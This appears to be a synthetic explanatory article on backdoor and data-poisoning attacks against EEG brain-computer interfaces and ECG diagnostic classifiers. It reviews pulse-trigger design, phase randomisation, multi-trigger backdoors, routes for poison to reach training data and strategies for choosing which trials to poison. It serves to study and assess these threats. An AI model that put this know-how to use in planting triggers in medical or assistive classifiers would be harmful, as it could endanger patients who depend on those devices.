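# Backdoors in EEG brain-computer interfaces and ECG diagnostic models

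## What do EEG and ECG classifiers do, and what is a backdoor in one?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Electrocardiography (ECG) does the same for the heart, usually through electrodes on the chest and limbs. Reading the traces by eye is slow, and Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* that monitoring for seizures may take 24 hours and heart monitoring in intensive care can go on for weeks. Hospitals and device makers therefore give part of the job to classifiers, machine-learning models that assign a stretch of recording to one of a few classes, such as "seizure" or "no seizure".

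A backdoor in such a classifier is a learned association that makes it give an answer an attacker has chosen whenever the recording contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain signals into commands for a computer, wheelchair or other device.

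### From the skin to an answer

EEG and ECG signals are both faint. *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 300 microvolts (millionths of a volt) for EEG and 0.01 to 4 millivolts for ECG, so the largest heart signals are more than ten times the size of the largest brain signals. An ECG has a shape that repeats with every beat. A small P wave appears as the heart's upper chambers activate, a tall spike called the QRS complex appears as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave follows as they recover. EEG has no such repeating shape. Each scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and the response of interest is often much smaller than the background.

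The recording chain is everything between the body and the classifier. In EEG, according to *A conceptual space for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces*, pairs of electrodes measure a voltage difference, an amplifier enlarges it 1,000 to 100,000 times, and a converter turns it into numbers, typically 256 to 512 per second. Filters then remove frequencies that mostly carry muscle noise, slow drift or hum from the mains supply. EEG software often also re-references the signals by subtracting a reference, such as the average of all channels, from every channel. An ECG chain has much the same parts, though not always in the same order. For example, the circuit in *BioShield-12*, a 2026 design for a wearable chest recorder, amplifies the signal 800-fold in two stages and filters out hum and drift before the converter.

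In one of the public datasets that Meng and colleagues used in 2020, volunteers faced a laptop that flashed six images in random order while 32 electrodes recorded their EEG at 2,048 samples per second. The researchers reduced this to 128 samples per second, kept only frequencies between 1 and 40 Hz, and extracted the one second of signal after each flash. They then clipped extreme values and rescaled the data to a standard mean and spread. Each flash produced a grid of 32 channels by 128 time points, or 4,096 numbers, which researchers call a trial. A classifier such as EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, labels each trial "target" or "non-target". In a working BCI, a controller would then act on that label.

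### The tasks

That dataset concerns the P300, a rise in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus, such as a flash of the item a person is watching for. BCI spellers rely on it. The user concentrates on a letter in a grid while rows and columns flash, and the speller picks the letter at the intersection of the row and column that evoke the strongest P300s. Wu and colleagues point out that an EEG speller may be the only remaining means of communication for some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who lose control of their muscles.

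Error-related negativity is a brain response to a mistake. In the dataset that backdoor papers repeatedly use, people used a P300 speller, and the classifier has to tell from their EEG whether the feedback they had just received was good or bad. Motor imagery classifiers instead use the change in activity over the brain's movement areas when someone imagines moving a hand or a foot. Imagining moving one hand mainly affects the opposite side of the brain, so a classifier can tell the left hand from the right.

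The other two tasks are diagnostic. A seizure detector labels stretches of EEG as seizure or not. An arrhythmia classifier names the heart rhythm in an ECG, and is often tested on data from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge. This dataset contains 8,528 recordings from a single pair of measuring points, most of them under a minute or so, in four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, also uses it.

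The accuracy of these classifiers varies considerably even without an attack. The ECG network that Chang and colleagues took from the challenge classified 85% of test recordings correctly. In 2020, Meng and colleagues tested EEGNet on people whose data it had not seen in training. It was right about 66% of the time on error feedback and 63% on motor imagery, both two-way choices. Measuring an attack's effect on a model that errs this often on untouched data requires separating the errors the attack causes from those the model already made.

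Diagnostic classifiers are already in use. In November 2025, Ceribell (2025), a US maker of bedside EEG equipment, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its seizure-detection algorithm for newborns, including premature ones, which extended its system to patients of all ages. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists another clearance in June 2026, for the company's EEG review software. According to AliveCor (2026), the FDA allows the AI in its handheld 12-lead ECG recorder to report 39 findings. Some ECG models now check for more than rhythm and conduction problems. *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) reports the clearance of EchoNext, which checks an ordinary 12-lead ECG for signs of conditions such as heart failure and valve disease. Smartwatches and adhesive patches record only a single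 lead. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2026 review, a single lead preserves the general shape of the waves but can lose details that some diagnoses need.

EEG-based BCIs are at an earlier stage, and much of the clinical work on them is still in trials. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interface training for upper-limb rehabilitation after subacute stroke*, Tong, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 32 stroke patients to four weeks of training with either a motor imagery BCI or a convincing sham.

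### How a backdoor gets in and what sets it off

An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small number of ordinary recordings, label them all with the target class (the answer the attacker wants) and get them into the training set. Once the trained model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a new recording, and the model returns the target class. Some EEG papers call the trigger the "backdoor key".

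Let *f* be the trained classifier, *v* the trigger and *t* the target class. The attacker adds pairs of the form (*a* + *v*, *t*) to the training set, where *a* is an ordinary recording. If the attack works, *f*(*x* + *v*) = *t* for nearly any new recording *x*, while *f*(*x*) is what it would have been without the attack. This can happen even if the developer makes no mistakes, because training strengthens whatever features predict the labels, and the trigger predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned samples.

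In their error-feedback experiment, Meng and colleagues took about 220 trials from one person, added a train of short pulses to each and labelled every one "good feedback". They mixed these with about 2,200 clean trials from 14 other people and trained classifiers on the result. Their attacker needed no knowledge of the clean trials or of the type of classifier. (In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the altered samples keep their correct labels, so a check of the labels finds nothing wrong.)

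An adversarial example is a recording altered so that a model misclassifies it, even though nobody has tampered with the model's training. In this attack, also called an evasion attack, the attacker takes a recording *x* whose correct class is *y* and computes a disturbance *d* such that *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, keeping every value of *d* below some limit so that the change is hard to see. Wu and colleagues describe one that could switch a BCI speller's output from "Y" to "N". Evasion attacks exploit weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness in advance and can choose a trigger that is convenient to deliver.

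Poisoning can also have a cruder aim, which is to make the model worse at everything. The two kinds of poisoning look very different to whoever tests the finished model, and two experiments on predicting hospital deaths from intensive-care records show how different. Chang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training records at random. The accuracy of one model type, a decision tree, fell from 0.865 to 0.776, and five other types hardly changed; at 50% all six failed badly. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), by contrast, a trigger in 5% of the training data worked 97% of the time. Random damage on a useful scale shows up in an ordinary accuracy test. A backdoor need not, because the test data do not contain the trigger. (Usage varies here. Wu and colleagues define poisoning attacks as ones that create backdoors,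 while Chang and colleagues file the accuracy-lowering kind separately, under attacks on availability.)

### Measuring a backdoor

Papers on these backdoors often report three numbers, and an invented example shows how they are related. Suppose a seizure detector has 2,000 training segments. An attacker who wants seizures to go unnoticed adds a trigger to 100 of them and labels them "no seizure". The poisoning rate is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. The test set has 100 segments with a seizure and 900 without. The attacker tries two triggers, a faint pulse and a burst of heavy noise, and trains a separate poisoned model for each.

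| Model | Trigger | Seizures detected, no trigger (of 100) | Seizure-free segments correct, no trigger (of 900) | BCA | Seizures called "no seizure" with trigger (of 100) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Faint pulse | 80 | 810 | 85% | 22 | 22% |
| Poisoned | Faint pulse | 79 | 810 | 84.5% | 95 | 95% |
| Clean | Heavy noise | 80 | 810 | 85% | 91 | 91% |
| Poisoned | Heavy noise | 79 | 810 | 84.5% | 95 | 95% |

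Balanced classification accuracy (BCA) is the average of the accuracies on each class, measured on clean test data. For the clean model, it is the average of 80% and 90%, or 85%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a model that always predicted "no seizure" would be right 90% of the time, even though its BCA would be 50%. An attacker wants the poisoned model's BCA to stay close to the clean model's, as it does in the table, so that routine testing doesn't reveal the attack.

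The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) calculate it only on samples from other classes, because classifying a seizure-free segment as "no seizure" doesn't show that the trigger worked. With more than two classes, they calculate the share for each non-target class and average the results.

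Both poisoned models in the table have an ASR of 95%, but only the result with the faint pulse is evidence of a backdoor. Heavy noise hides the seizure, so the clean model also misses 91 of the 100, and poisoning can account for at most the other four misses. With the faint pulse, the clean model misses only 22%, which is 73 points lower than the poisoned model. It misses 20% with no trigger, so the pulse itself has little effect on it. An ASR is therefore little evidence of a backdoor until someone has tested the same trigger, at the same strength, on a model trained without poison.

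Meng and colleagues ran this control in 2020. On the error-feedback task, their strongest pulse had an ASR of 28% against a clean version of DeepCNN, a larger network than EEGNet, and 99% after poisoning. The backdoor is real, but the pulse achieved more than a quarter of that rate without it.

The 2020 ASR is probably not the same quantity as the one in the 2024 formula. On the P300 data, clean EEGNet misclassified about a third of all trials, yet its ASR was below 1%. Only one image in six was a target, so missed targets alone cannot explain that many errors, and the model must have labeled many non-targets as "target" even without a trigger. Most likely, the 2020 count left those trials out and included only ones the model had first classified correctly. The 2024 formula would count them all as successes.

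Poisoning rates also need careful reading, because they can be calculated differently. In 2020, Meng and colleagues added 220 poisoned trials to 2,200 clean ones and divided by the number of clean trials to get a rate of 10%. The poisoned trials made up about 9% of the full training set. In 2024, they instead converted 5% of the existing training trials, which left the total unchanged.

### The routes in

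These attacks depend on poisoned data, or an already poisoned model, being able to reach a developer. Researchers have proposed four main routes, but they support them mostly by argument, because their experiments typically begin with poison they put in place themselves.

The simplest route for an attacker is to publish a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to use it. Labelled brain recordings are expensive to collect, and Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) observe in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that developers without a neuroscience background have a strong incentive to use public datasets, which come with no guarantee of integrity. Meng and colleagues add that people rarely look at raw EEG, and that a bad trial is harder to spot by eye than a bad photograph.

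An insider could plant a backdoor more directly, since anyone who collects the data, processes them or helps build the classifier could add altered samples. Chang and colleagues also worry about outside suppliers of machine-learning services, who may control a hospital's training data or model, and about criminals who plant malware where the data are stored.

A developer may also adapt a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large dataset. The model may already contain a backdoor, which the developer can't find by inspecting their own training data. Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020), built backdoors of this kind for brain scans and for ECG arrhythmia classification. Bagley and colleagues expect this risk to grow as EEG researchers adopt large, publicly distributed models.

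The last route is joint training, usually called federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model together and exchange only updates to the model, so patient data never leave the hospital that holds them. Because participants can't inspect the data behind each other's updates, one dishonest participant could in principle insert a backdoor into the shared model. There is little evidence that a single participant is enough. When Chang and colleagues simulated the attack on an ECG classifier trained by 100 participants, the attacker controlled at least 20 of them in every test.

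## How does the narrow period pulse backdoor work, and how often does it succeed?

The first EEG backdoor used a narrow period pulse (NPP) as its trigger, a repeating train of short rectangular pulses added to the recording. Meng and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 preprint with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the 2023 journal version, they halved the rate to 5%, replaced a two-class motor imagery dataset with a four-class one, changed the strength of the pulses and reported balanced classification accuracy (BCA) instead of plain accuracy. The two versions share a title and method, but their results are not interchangeable.

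In both versions, the researchers used software to add the pulses to public EEG datasets. They suggest that electromagnetic interference around the electrodes could add the same pulses to a live recording, much as mains wiring adds a 50 or 60 Hz hum, but they leave testing this to future work.

### The pulse

An NPP has a period *T*, an amplitude *a* and a duty cycle *d*, which is the share of each period for which the pulse is on. At time *t* its value is

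- *a*, if *nT* ≤ *t* < *nT* + *dT*
- 0, if *nT* + *dT* ≤ *t* < (*n* + 1)*T*

where *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on counts the periods. In a digital recording with *f* samples per second, each period is *Tf* samples long and the pulse is on for *dTf* of them.

In the journal version, the motor imagery data has 250 samples per second, and the main experiments used a pulse with a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%. Each period is therefore 0.2 × 250 = 50 samples long, and the pulse lasts for 5 of them. Counting from zero, the attacker adds *a* to samples 0 to 4, 50 to 54, 100 to 104 and so on. The classifier uses two seconds of signal per trial, which contain 10 pulses, so 50 of the 500 samples are altered.

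Preprocessing changes the pulses before they reach the classifier. Meng and colleagues reduced the data to 128 samples per second, so each 20-millisecond pulse covers only two or three samples. They also filtered out everything below 4 Hz and above 40 Hz, which distorts the pulses' square shape, but they found that this does not remove the trigger.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Active Poisoning*, a later study from the same group, write the poisoning step as a matrix sum:

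*X*′ = *X* + **1** · *x*\*

*X* is the ordinary trial, a grid with one row per channel and one column per time point. *x*\* is a single row containing the pulse train, and **1** is a column of ones, one for each channel. Multiplying the two copies the same pulse train into every channel. The attacker therefore has only one simple waveform to design, whereas most earlier attacks on EEG models needed a different and complicated disturbance for each channel. (Identical pulses in every channel would vanish if the software subtracted the channel average, so Meng and colleagues also tried adding them to only some of the channels.)

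### Attacking without knowing when a trial starts

Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows in advance the dimensions of a trial, the sampling rate, the typical signal size and what the labels mean. The attacker also needs some ordinary EEG of the same kind to poison.

Attackers are much less likely to know when a trial starts. In the motor imagery data, for example, the classifier's two-second window opens half a second after a prompt on the user's screen, which an attacker at a distance can't easily see. If every poisoned sample had its pulses at time points 0 to 4, 50 to 54 and so on, a model could learn to detect raised values at exactly those points, and pulses that started at some other moment would usually miss them. If all 50 possible offsets are equally likely, a pulse five time points long even partly overlaps the learned positions in only 9 of the 50 cases, or 18%.

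Meng and colleagues solved this by delaying the pulses by a random phase φ, which they drew separately for each poisoned sample. The pulse is now on when *nT* + φ ≤ *t* < *nT* + φ + *dT*. With φ = 0.06 seconds, the motor imagery pulses move to samples 15 to 19, 65 to 69 and so on. Since the pulses appear in different places in different poisoned samples, the label can still be predicted from their presence but no longer from their exact position.

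The repeating pulse train helps the attack. If the pulses run through the whole trial, their offset is always one of the same 50, whether the attacker switched them on a second or an hour earlier. The experiments drew φ from between 0 and 0.8*T*, which covers about 41 of these offsets, so each appears about five times among the 202 poisoned samples. The study's two neural networks, EEGNet and DeepCNN, are also well suited to learning such a pattern. Both are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters along the whole trial, so a filter that has learned the shape of a pulse can respond to it wherever it occurs.

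With random phases, the ASRs were much higher than those of clean models given the same pulses. Meng and colleagues conclude that the attack is "insensitive to the start of EEG trials". This comparison shows that the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the start time, but not whether it works as well as it does with perfectly aligned pulses.

Wu and colleagues called the pulse the most practical attack on BCIs to date in their 2021 review. Earlier attacks had to tailor the disturbance to each trial and each channel, needed the complete trial before they could compute it, and then had to line it up with the trial's start. The pulse needs none of this. (Dongrui Wu, the review's first author, is also the senior author of the pulse papers, so this is not an outside assessment.)

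Some attacks would still require timing. In a P300 speller, a continuous pulse train would push the classification of every flash towards "target", leaving no letter ahead of the others. That would make the speller useless, but an attacker who wanted it to type a particular letter would have to switch the pulses on for some flashes and off for others. An attacker who only wanted a motor imagery system to keep outputting "right hand" could leave the pulses on.

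### The experiments

For each run, Meng and colleagues took the trials to be poisoned from one person, the test trials from another, and clean training data from everyone else in the dataset. They kept the person whose trials were poisoned fixed while each of the others took a turn as the test person (leave-one-subject-out testing). They repeated this procedure 10 times, each time picking at random the person whose trials would be poisoned. With nine people in the motor imagery dataset, this gives 8 × 10 = 80 runs.

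| | Error feedback | Motor imagery | P300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Channels | 56 | 22 | 32 |
| Length of a trial | 1.3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Classes | Good, bad | Left hand, right hand, feet, tongue | Target, non-target |
| Target class of the attack | Good | Right hand | Target |
| Clean training trials per run | about 2,750 | 4,032 | about 7,250 |
| Poisoned trials per run | about 137 | 202 | about 363 |
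| Test trials per run | 340 | 576 | about 3,300 |
| Runs | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Pulse amplitudes, as a share of the signal's spread | 10%, 20%, 30% | 30%, 40%, 50% | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% |

The 5% poisoning rate is again a share of the clean training trials. The researchers picked the trials to poison at random and gave them all the target label, so some already belonged to the target class. In motor imagery, about a quarter of the 202 poisoned trials should already have belonged to it, which leaves roughly 150 trials per run with a wrong label.

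The researchers trained EEGNet, DeepCNN and a traditional model on each dataset. The traditional models first combine the channels to bring out the brain response of interest, using xDAWN for error feedback and P300, and common spatial patterns (CSP) for motor imagery. They then pass the result to logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs.

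Using a separate person for the poison is a strength of this design because the attack can't succeed on the triggered test trials just by having the model recognize the person whose data the attacker altered. But that person came from the same dataset as everyone else, and so took part in the same experiment with the same electrode layout. If an outsider recorded their own EEG and secretly added it to someone else's training set, it would probably match the original data less closely, and the experiments don't show how much that would matter.

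The number of runs can also make the sample look larger than it is. All 80 motor imagery runs use data from the same nine people. With 10 random draws from nine people, at least one person must have supplied the poisoned data more than once. Averaging over the runs reduces the effect of chance in who was chosen and how training went, but it provides little evidence of how the attack would vary across a larger population.

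### How often it worked

When Meng and colleagues tried the pulse on clean models, the attack success rates were very low. After poisoning, they were much higher, and the balanced classification accuracies stayed very close to those of the clean models.

The size of the effect depends on the model, the dataset and the strength of the pulse. DeepCNN's rise from 28% to 99% in the 2020 preprint took 10% poisoning and the strongest pulse. In the journal version, Meng and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. The ASR climbed with the poisoning rate, while the BCA hardly moved. A rate of 4% was generally enough for an average ASR of 60% on error feedback and motor imagery, and 1% was enough for 80% on P300.

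These percentages amount to few trials. For error feedback, 4% is about 110 trials, roughly a third of what one volunteer produced. For P300, 1% is about 73 trials, roughly 2% of one person's recording. An attacker who contributed one person's data to a shared dataset would have more than enough trials.

The 2023 ASR, like the 2020 one, seems to count only trials that the model would otherwise get right, so an ASR of 60% is probably not a share of all trials. On the same three datasets, with nearly the same preprocessing, Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that a clean EEGNet had a BCA of 65.95% on error feedback and 63.02% on P300 when tested on people it had not seen. If the 2023 ASR included the model's ordinary errors, its very small baselines would probably be much larger.

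Suppose that is so, and that the error-feedback model is equally accurate on both classes. Out of 100 "bad feedback" trials, it classifies about 66 correctly and the other 34 as "good feedback". With an ASR of 60%, the pulse flips about 40 of the 66, so the model classifies about 74 of the 100 trials as "good feedback", provided the pulse doesn't also correct any of its earlier errors. The pulse adds a substantial 40 percentage points to the rate of the answer the attacker wants, but the model's ordinary errors account for nearly half of the final 74.

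In motor imagery, the clean EEGNet of 2024 had a BCA of 47.94%, compared with 25% for guessing among four classes. Meng and colleagues call their 2023 baselines "fairly high" for a model tested on a new person. That standard is reasonable for research on this problem because brain signals differ a lot between people, but it is low for a device. A wheelchair that misclassified about half of its user's commands would be dangerous even without an attacker.

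The modest accuracy makes the attack easier to hide, because a loss of a point or two is hard to notice when accuracy already varies widely between people. It may also make the backdoor easier to learn, since genuine brain responses predict the label only loosely across people, whereas the pulse looks the same in everyone and always comes with the same label. A model trained on a user's own EEG has better genuine features to rely on, and a little fine-tuning on the test person's data did raise the BCA and lower the ASR. Results for models used on new people without calibration therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for calibrated systems without a separate test.

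The poisoned trials add extra "good feedback" labels, some of them wrong, to a training set that the researchers had carefully balanced. This alone could bias a model towards "good feedback", with or without a pulse. Training a model on the same relabelled trials without pulses would have been a useful further control, because it would have measured this bias. The bias is unlikely to explain the main result, however, because the ASR also rose with the amplitude of the pulse in the test trials, and a general preference for one label would not depend on amplitude.

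### How large is the pulse?

The strongest P300 pulse in the table has an amplitude of 1.5% of the signal's spread, and the weakest motor imagery pulse has an amplitude of 30%. This difference doesn't show that the P300 attack is about twenty times harder to see.

Meng and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the EEG in each channel and set the pulse amplitude to a percentage of the average across channels. They attribute the differences between datasets to the very different magnitudes of the raw signals, which they say come from hardware and experimental set-up. Sweat, movement and the slow electrical settling of the electrodes can also make the baseline of a raw EEG channel drift a long way, which increases the standard deviation.

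For example, suppose the brain activity in a channel has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, and slow drift raises the total standard deviation to 1,000 microvolts. A pulse set to 1% of that total is 10 microvolts, as large as the typical brain activity. In a second recording with the same brain activity but no drift, a 30% pulse is only 3 microvolts. After a filter removes the drift, the 1% pulse is more than three times the size of the 30% pulse.

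A similar effect may partly explain why P300 was so easy to attack, with 80% success from 1% poisoning. The pulse could be tiny compared with the raw recording but prominent in the filtered signal that the classifier receives. A fairer measure of visibility would compare the pulse with the filtered EEG, in the frequency range that a clinician or classifier would use.

Researchers disagree about whether people would notice the pulses. Meng and colleagues plotted trials from each dataset before and after poisoning and judged that the poisoned EEG looked normal, but *Professor X* (2024), which proposes a rival EEG backdoor, describes samples poisoned with the pulse as "non-stealthy". Neither judgement settles much, because a few plots can't show whether trained readers would pick out the poisoned trials, and researchers proposing a competing trigger have an interest in finding the older one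 conspicuous. A person looking through raw data might well miss the pulses, but a computer could find them much more easily by searching for a pattern that repeats exactly every 0.2 seconds.

As expected, larger pulses raised the ASR, whether the researchers enlarged them in the poisoned training samples or in the test trials. The two amplitudes didn't need to match. On P300, test pulses anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5% of the spread gave similar ASRs. This 2.5-fold tolerance would help a physical attacker, who can't be sure how strong a signal induced from outside the body will be when it reaches the amplifier. However, the result comes from one dataset, and the other two needed much larger percentages.

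### Pulses of the wrong shape

The researchers ran a similar test on the timing of the pulses. They made nine versions of the trigger, with periods of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second and duty cycles of 5%, 10% and 15%. They trained models with each version and attacked them with all nine, which gives 81 combinations for every model and dataset.

For the six versions with a period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, the ASR was high whether or not the training and test pulses matched. A model poisoned with 10 pulses per second also responded to 5 per second, and vice versa. The models had evidently learned a looser pattern than the exact waveform, perhaps any run of brief spikes. This makes the attack easier, but it also creates a risk for the attacker, because a faulty cable or nearby machine that produced similar pulses could trigger the backdoor by accident. The steady BCAs suggest that this rarely happened in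 the three datasets, but those are recordings from research studies, and hospitals have a lot of electrical equipment that could cause such interference.

On error feedback and motor imagery, the ASRs were relatively low when either the training or the test pulse had a period of 1 second. For motor imagery, filtering may be part of the reason. A train that repeats once a second has some of its strength at 1, 2 and 3 Hz, which the 4 Hz cut-off removes. A train that repeats every 0.2 seconds has nothing below 5 Hz except a constant offset, so the cut-off removes only that. Filtering can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the researchers used the same 1 to 40 Hz filter for error feedback and P300 but report the weakness only for error feedback. They conclude that the effect of the pulse's settings may depend on the task.

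### A trigger for each class

With one trigger, the attacker can push the model towards only one answer. That may be enough to hide errors or force a single movement, but to steer a device, they would need to be able to produce any of its commands.

Meng and colleagues planted several backdoors in the same model, each with its own waveform. For motor imagery, they paired the pulse with "left hand", a sawtooth wave with "right hand", a sine wave with "tongue" and a chirp (a wave whose frequency changes over time) with "feet". For error feedback, they paired the pulse with "good" and a sine wave with "bad", and for P300, the pulse with "target" and a sawtooth wave with "non-target". The attack success rates (ASRs) were generally much higher than the baselines for all of these triggers.

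The trigger can be a smooth wave instead of a narrow pulse, and a model can learn to distinguish four triggers while still learning the original task. A search for square pulses would miss a backdoor that uses a sine wave, which is also harder to distinguish from the brain's own rhythms. Using several triggers makes the attack somewhat more complex, because each one needs its own poisoned samples and the attacker must deliver the right waveform at the right moment.

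### The model that resisted

The combination of CSP and logistic regression, which the researchers used only for motor imagery, was more resilient to the single pulse than the other models and showed "strong resilience" to the four-trigger version. The researchers don't explain why, and they list improving the attack on such models as future work.

The likely reason is that CSP features usually omit the signal's shape and timing, including the regular spikes that a convolutional network can learn to spot. CSP finds weighted sums of the channels whose variance differs as much as possible between classes, because imagining a movement changes the strength of the brain's rhythms over the movement areas. The classifier usually receives only the logarithm of each sum's variance over the trial.

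The pulse adds very little variance. A train with amplitude *a* and duty cycle *d* has a variance of *a*²*d*(1 − *d*), which is 0.09*a*² for a duty cycle of 10%. The strongest motor imagery pulse had an amplitude of half the signal's standard deviation, so it adds 0.09 × 0.25, or about 2%, to the variance of a typical channel. The weakest adds less than 1%. Natural variation from trial to trial would easily swamp a change of that size. (This is a rough estimate. Filtering changes the proportions, and some weighted sums would amplify a pulse that is common to all channels while others would cancel it.)

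This explanation also fits with Meng and colleagues singling out CSP rather than traditional models in general. The xDAWN method, which they used for the other two tasks, is designed to bring out a brain response that unfolds over time. It is normally followed by a classifier that receives the time course, so a pulse can still leave a recognizable mark. If the explanation is right, CSP protects the model by discarding the information that the trigger relies on, and this protection should fail against a trigger that changes what CSP measures. In 2024, Meng and colleagues tried such a trigger, a spatial filter that remixes the channels, and it reached an ASR of 98.22% against the same kind of model.

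## What other backdoors have been built into EEG models?

The narrow period pulse (NPP) is a fixed waveform that an attacker adds to a recording. Later researchers planted it in data from other people, replaced it with a rule for mixing channels, and hid triggers in correctly labeled training samples. They tested these designs by editing data files. Two of the newer triggers depend on the recording they alter, so an attacker would need access to the software that processes the EEG.

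### Poison in borrowed recordings

A new BCI user normally has to complete a calibration session so that the developer can collect labelled trials. Transfer learning shortens or removes this session by training on other people's recordings. Jiang and colleagues tested whether poisoning those recordings would put a backdoor in the new user's model. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a dataset in which some trials contain the trigger and a false label. A developer downloads it and trains a model for a new user, and the attacker later adds the trigger to that user's EEG. Dataset hosts often ask people to state their affiliation before downloading, so the attacker may know who has the poisoned data.

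Before training, the developer usually aligns the recordings, because the strength of the signals and the relationships between channels vary from person to person. Jiang and colleagues used a method called Euclidean alignment. For a person with *N* trials, each a grid *X*ₙ of channels by time points, it computes

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *X*ₙ*X*ₙᵀ

and replaces each trial with

*X̂*ₙ = *R*^(−1/2) *X*ₙ

*R* is a square grid with one row and one column per channel. Its diagonal holds the average power of each channel, and the other entries measure how closely each pair of channels rises and falls together. If two unrelated channels have average powers of 4 and 1, the formula halves the first channel. After alignment, everyone's *R* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method needs no labels, so it also works on the new user's unlabelled trials.

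A little algebra shows why the pulse can survive this step. With *x*\* as the pulse train and **1** as the column of ones that copies it into every channel, an aligned poisoned trial is

*R*^(−1/2)(*X* + **1** · *x*\*) = *R*^(−1/2)*X* + (*R*^(−1/2)**1**) · *x*\*

Alignment changes the size of the pulses in each channel and can turn them upside down, but it doesn't change their timing. The rhythm a network has learned is therefore still present in the EEG of a person it has never seen.

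### Choosing which trials to poison

The earlier pulse experiments picked the trials to poison at random. Jiang and colleagues tried to make the same number of poisoned trials more effective by borrowing from active learning, in which a developer who can label only a few samples picks the most useful ones. Those are often the samples a model is least sure about. In two of their strategies, the researchers did the opposite and poisoned the non-target trials that a model classified most confidently.

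An attacker can add a pulse to a non-target trial and relabel it "target". If the trial already looked a bit like a target, the network can fit the false label without relying much on the pulse, but if it was plainly a non-target, the pulse is the only good clue to the new label. Jiang and colleagues also expect that a trigger strong enough to change a confident classification will change a less confident one.

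They tested four basic strategies:

- **Least uncertainty.** The attacker trains a model on the source data and picks the non-target trials with the lowest entropy, −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the model's probability for class *y*.
- **Smallest model change.** The attacker picks the trials that would change the trained model least if it learned from them with their true labels. The approximate change is (*f*(*x*) − *y*)*x*, where *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability of "target" and *y* is 0 for a non-target. The change is small when *f*(*x*) is close to zero, so this strategy tends to favour the same confident cases.
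- **Greatest diversity.** The attacker picks trials that are far from their nearest neighbour, which spreads the poison across the data but can select oddities.
- **Representative and diverse.** The attacker sorts the trials into as many clusters as there are trials to poison, and takes the one closest to the centre of each.

The trials the model classifies most confidently may be similar to each other, so Jiang and colleagues also combined each of the first two strategies with the diversity score, for a total of six strategies.

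### How much the choice helped

The experiments used the P300 and error-feedback data and the left-hand and right-hand classes from two motor imagery datasets. Each person took a turn as the new user while everyone else supplied the source data, and the researchers repeated the procedure five times. They poisoned 5% of the source trials, which is about 58 trials in the first motor imagery dataset, where eight people supplied 144 source trials each.

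The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for random choice and two of the strategies. ShallowCNN is similar to DeepCNN but smaller, and has a single convolutional block.

| Dataset | Network | Clean model | Random choice | Smallest model change | Smallest change plus diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 0.4% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 0.1% | 79.0% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
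| P300 | ShallowCNN | 0.3% | 31.8% | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| Error feedback | EEGNet | 1.5% | 78.1% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Error feedback | DeepCNN | 2.4% | 75.8% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Error feedback | ShallowCNN | 7.1% | 38.1% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| Motor imagery 1 | EEGNet | 4.5% | 96.6% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Motor imagery 1 | DeepCNN | 0.3% | 61.6% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Motor imagery 1 | ShallowCNN | 0.0% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 29.9% |
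| Motor imagery 2 | EEGNet | 0.7% | 73.4% | 83.1% | 84.8% |
| Motor imagery 2 | DeepCNN | 0.2% | 56.1% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Motor imagery 2 | ShallowCNN | 12.5% | 33.1% | 63.3% | 92.0% |

Choosing the trials carefully helped in every row, usually most where random choice did badly. The advantage shrank as the poisoning rate rose towards 10%. Accuracy on clean trials mostly stayed within a few points of the clean model's. The clearest exception was ShallowCNN on the first motor imagery dataset, where smallest-change poisoning lowered the balanced classification accuracy (BCA) from 74.0% to 68.6% but achieved an ASR of only 17%.

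Jiang and colleagues state that they calculated the ASR only on non-target trials that the model had first classified correctly, which makes it more likely that the group's earlier pulse papers did the same. In the best EEGNet result on P300, the attack therefore succeeded on 94.3% of the non-target trials that the model had classified correctly, and the model's BCA was only 61.4%.

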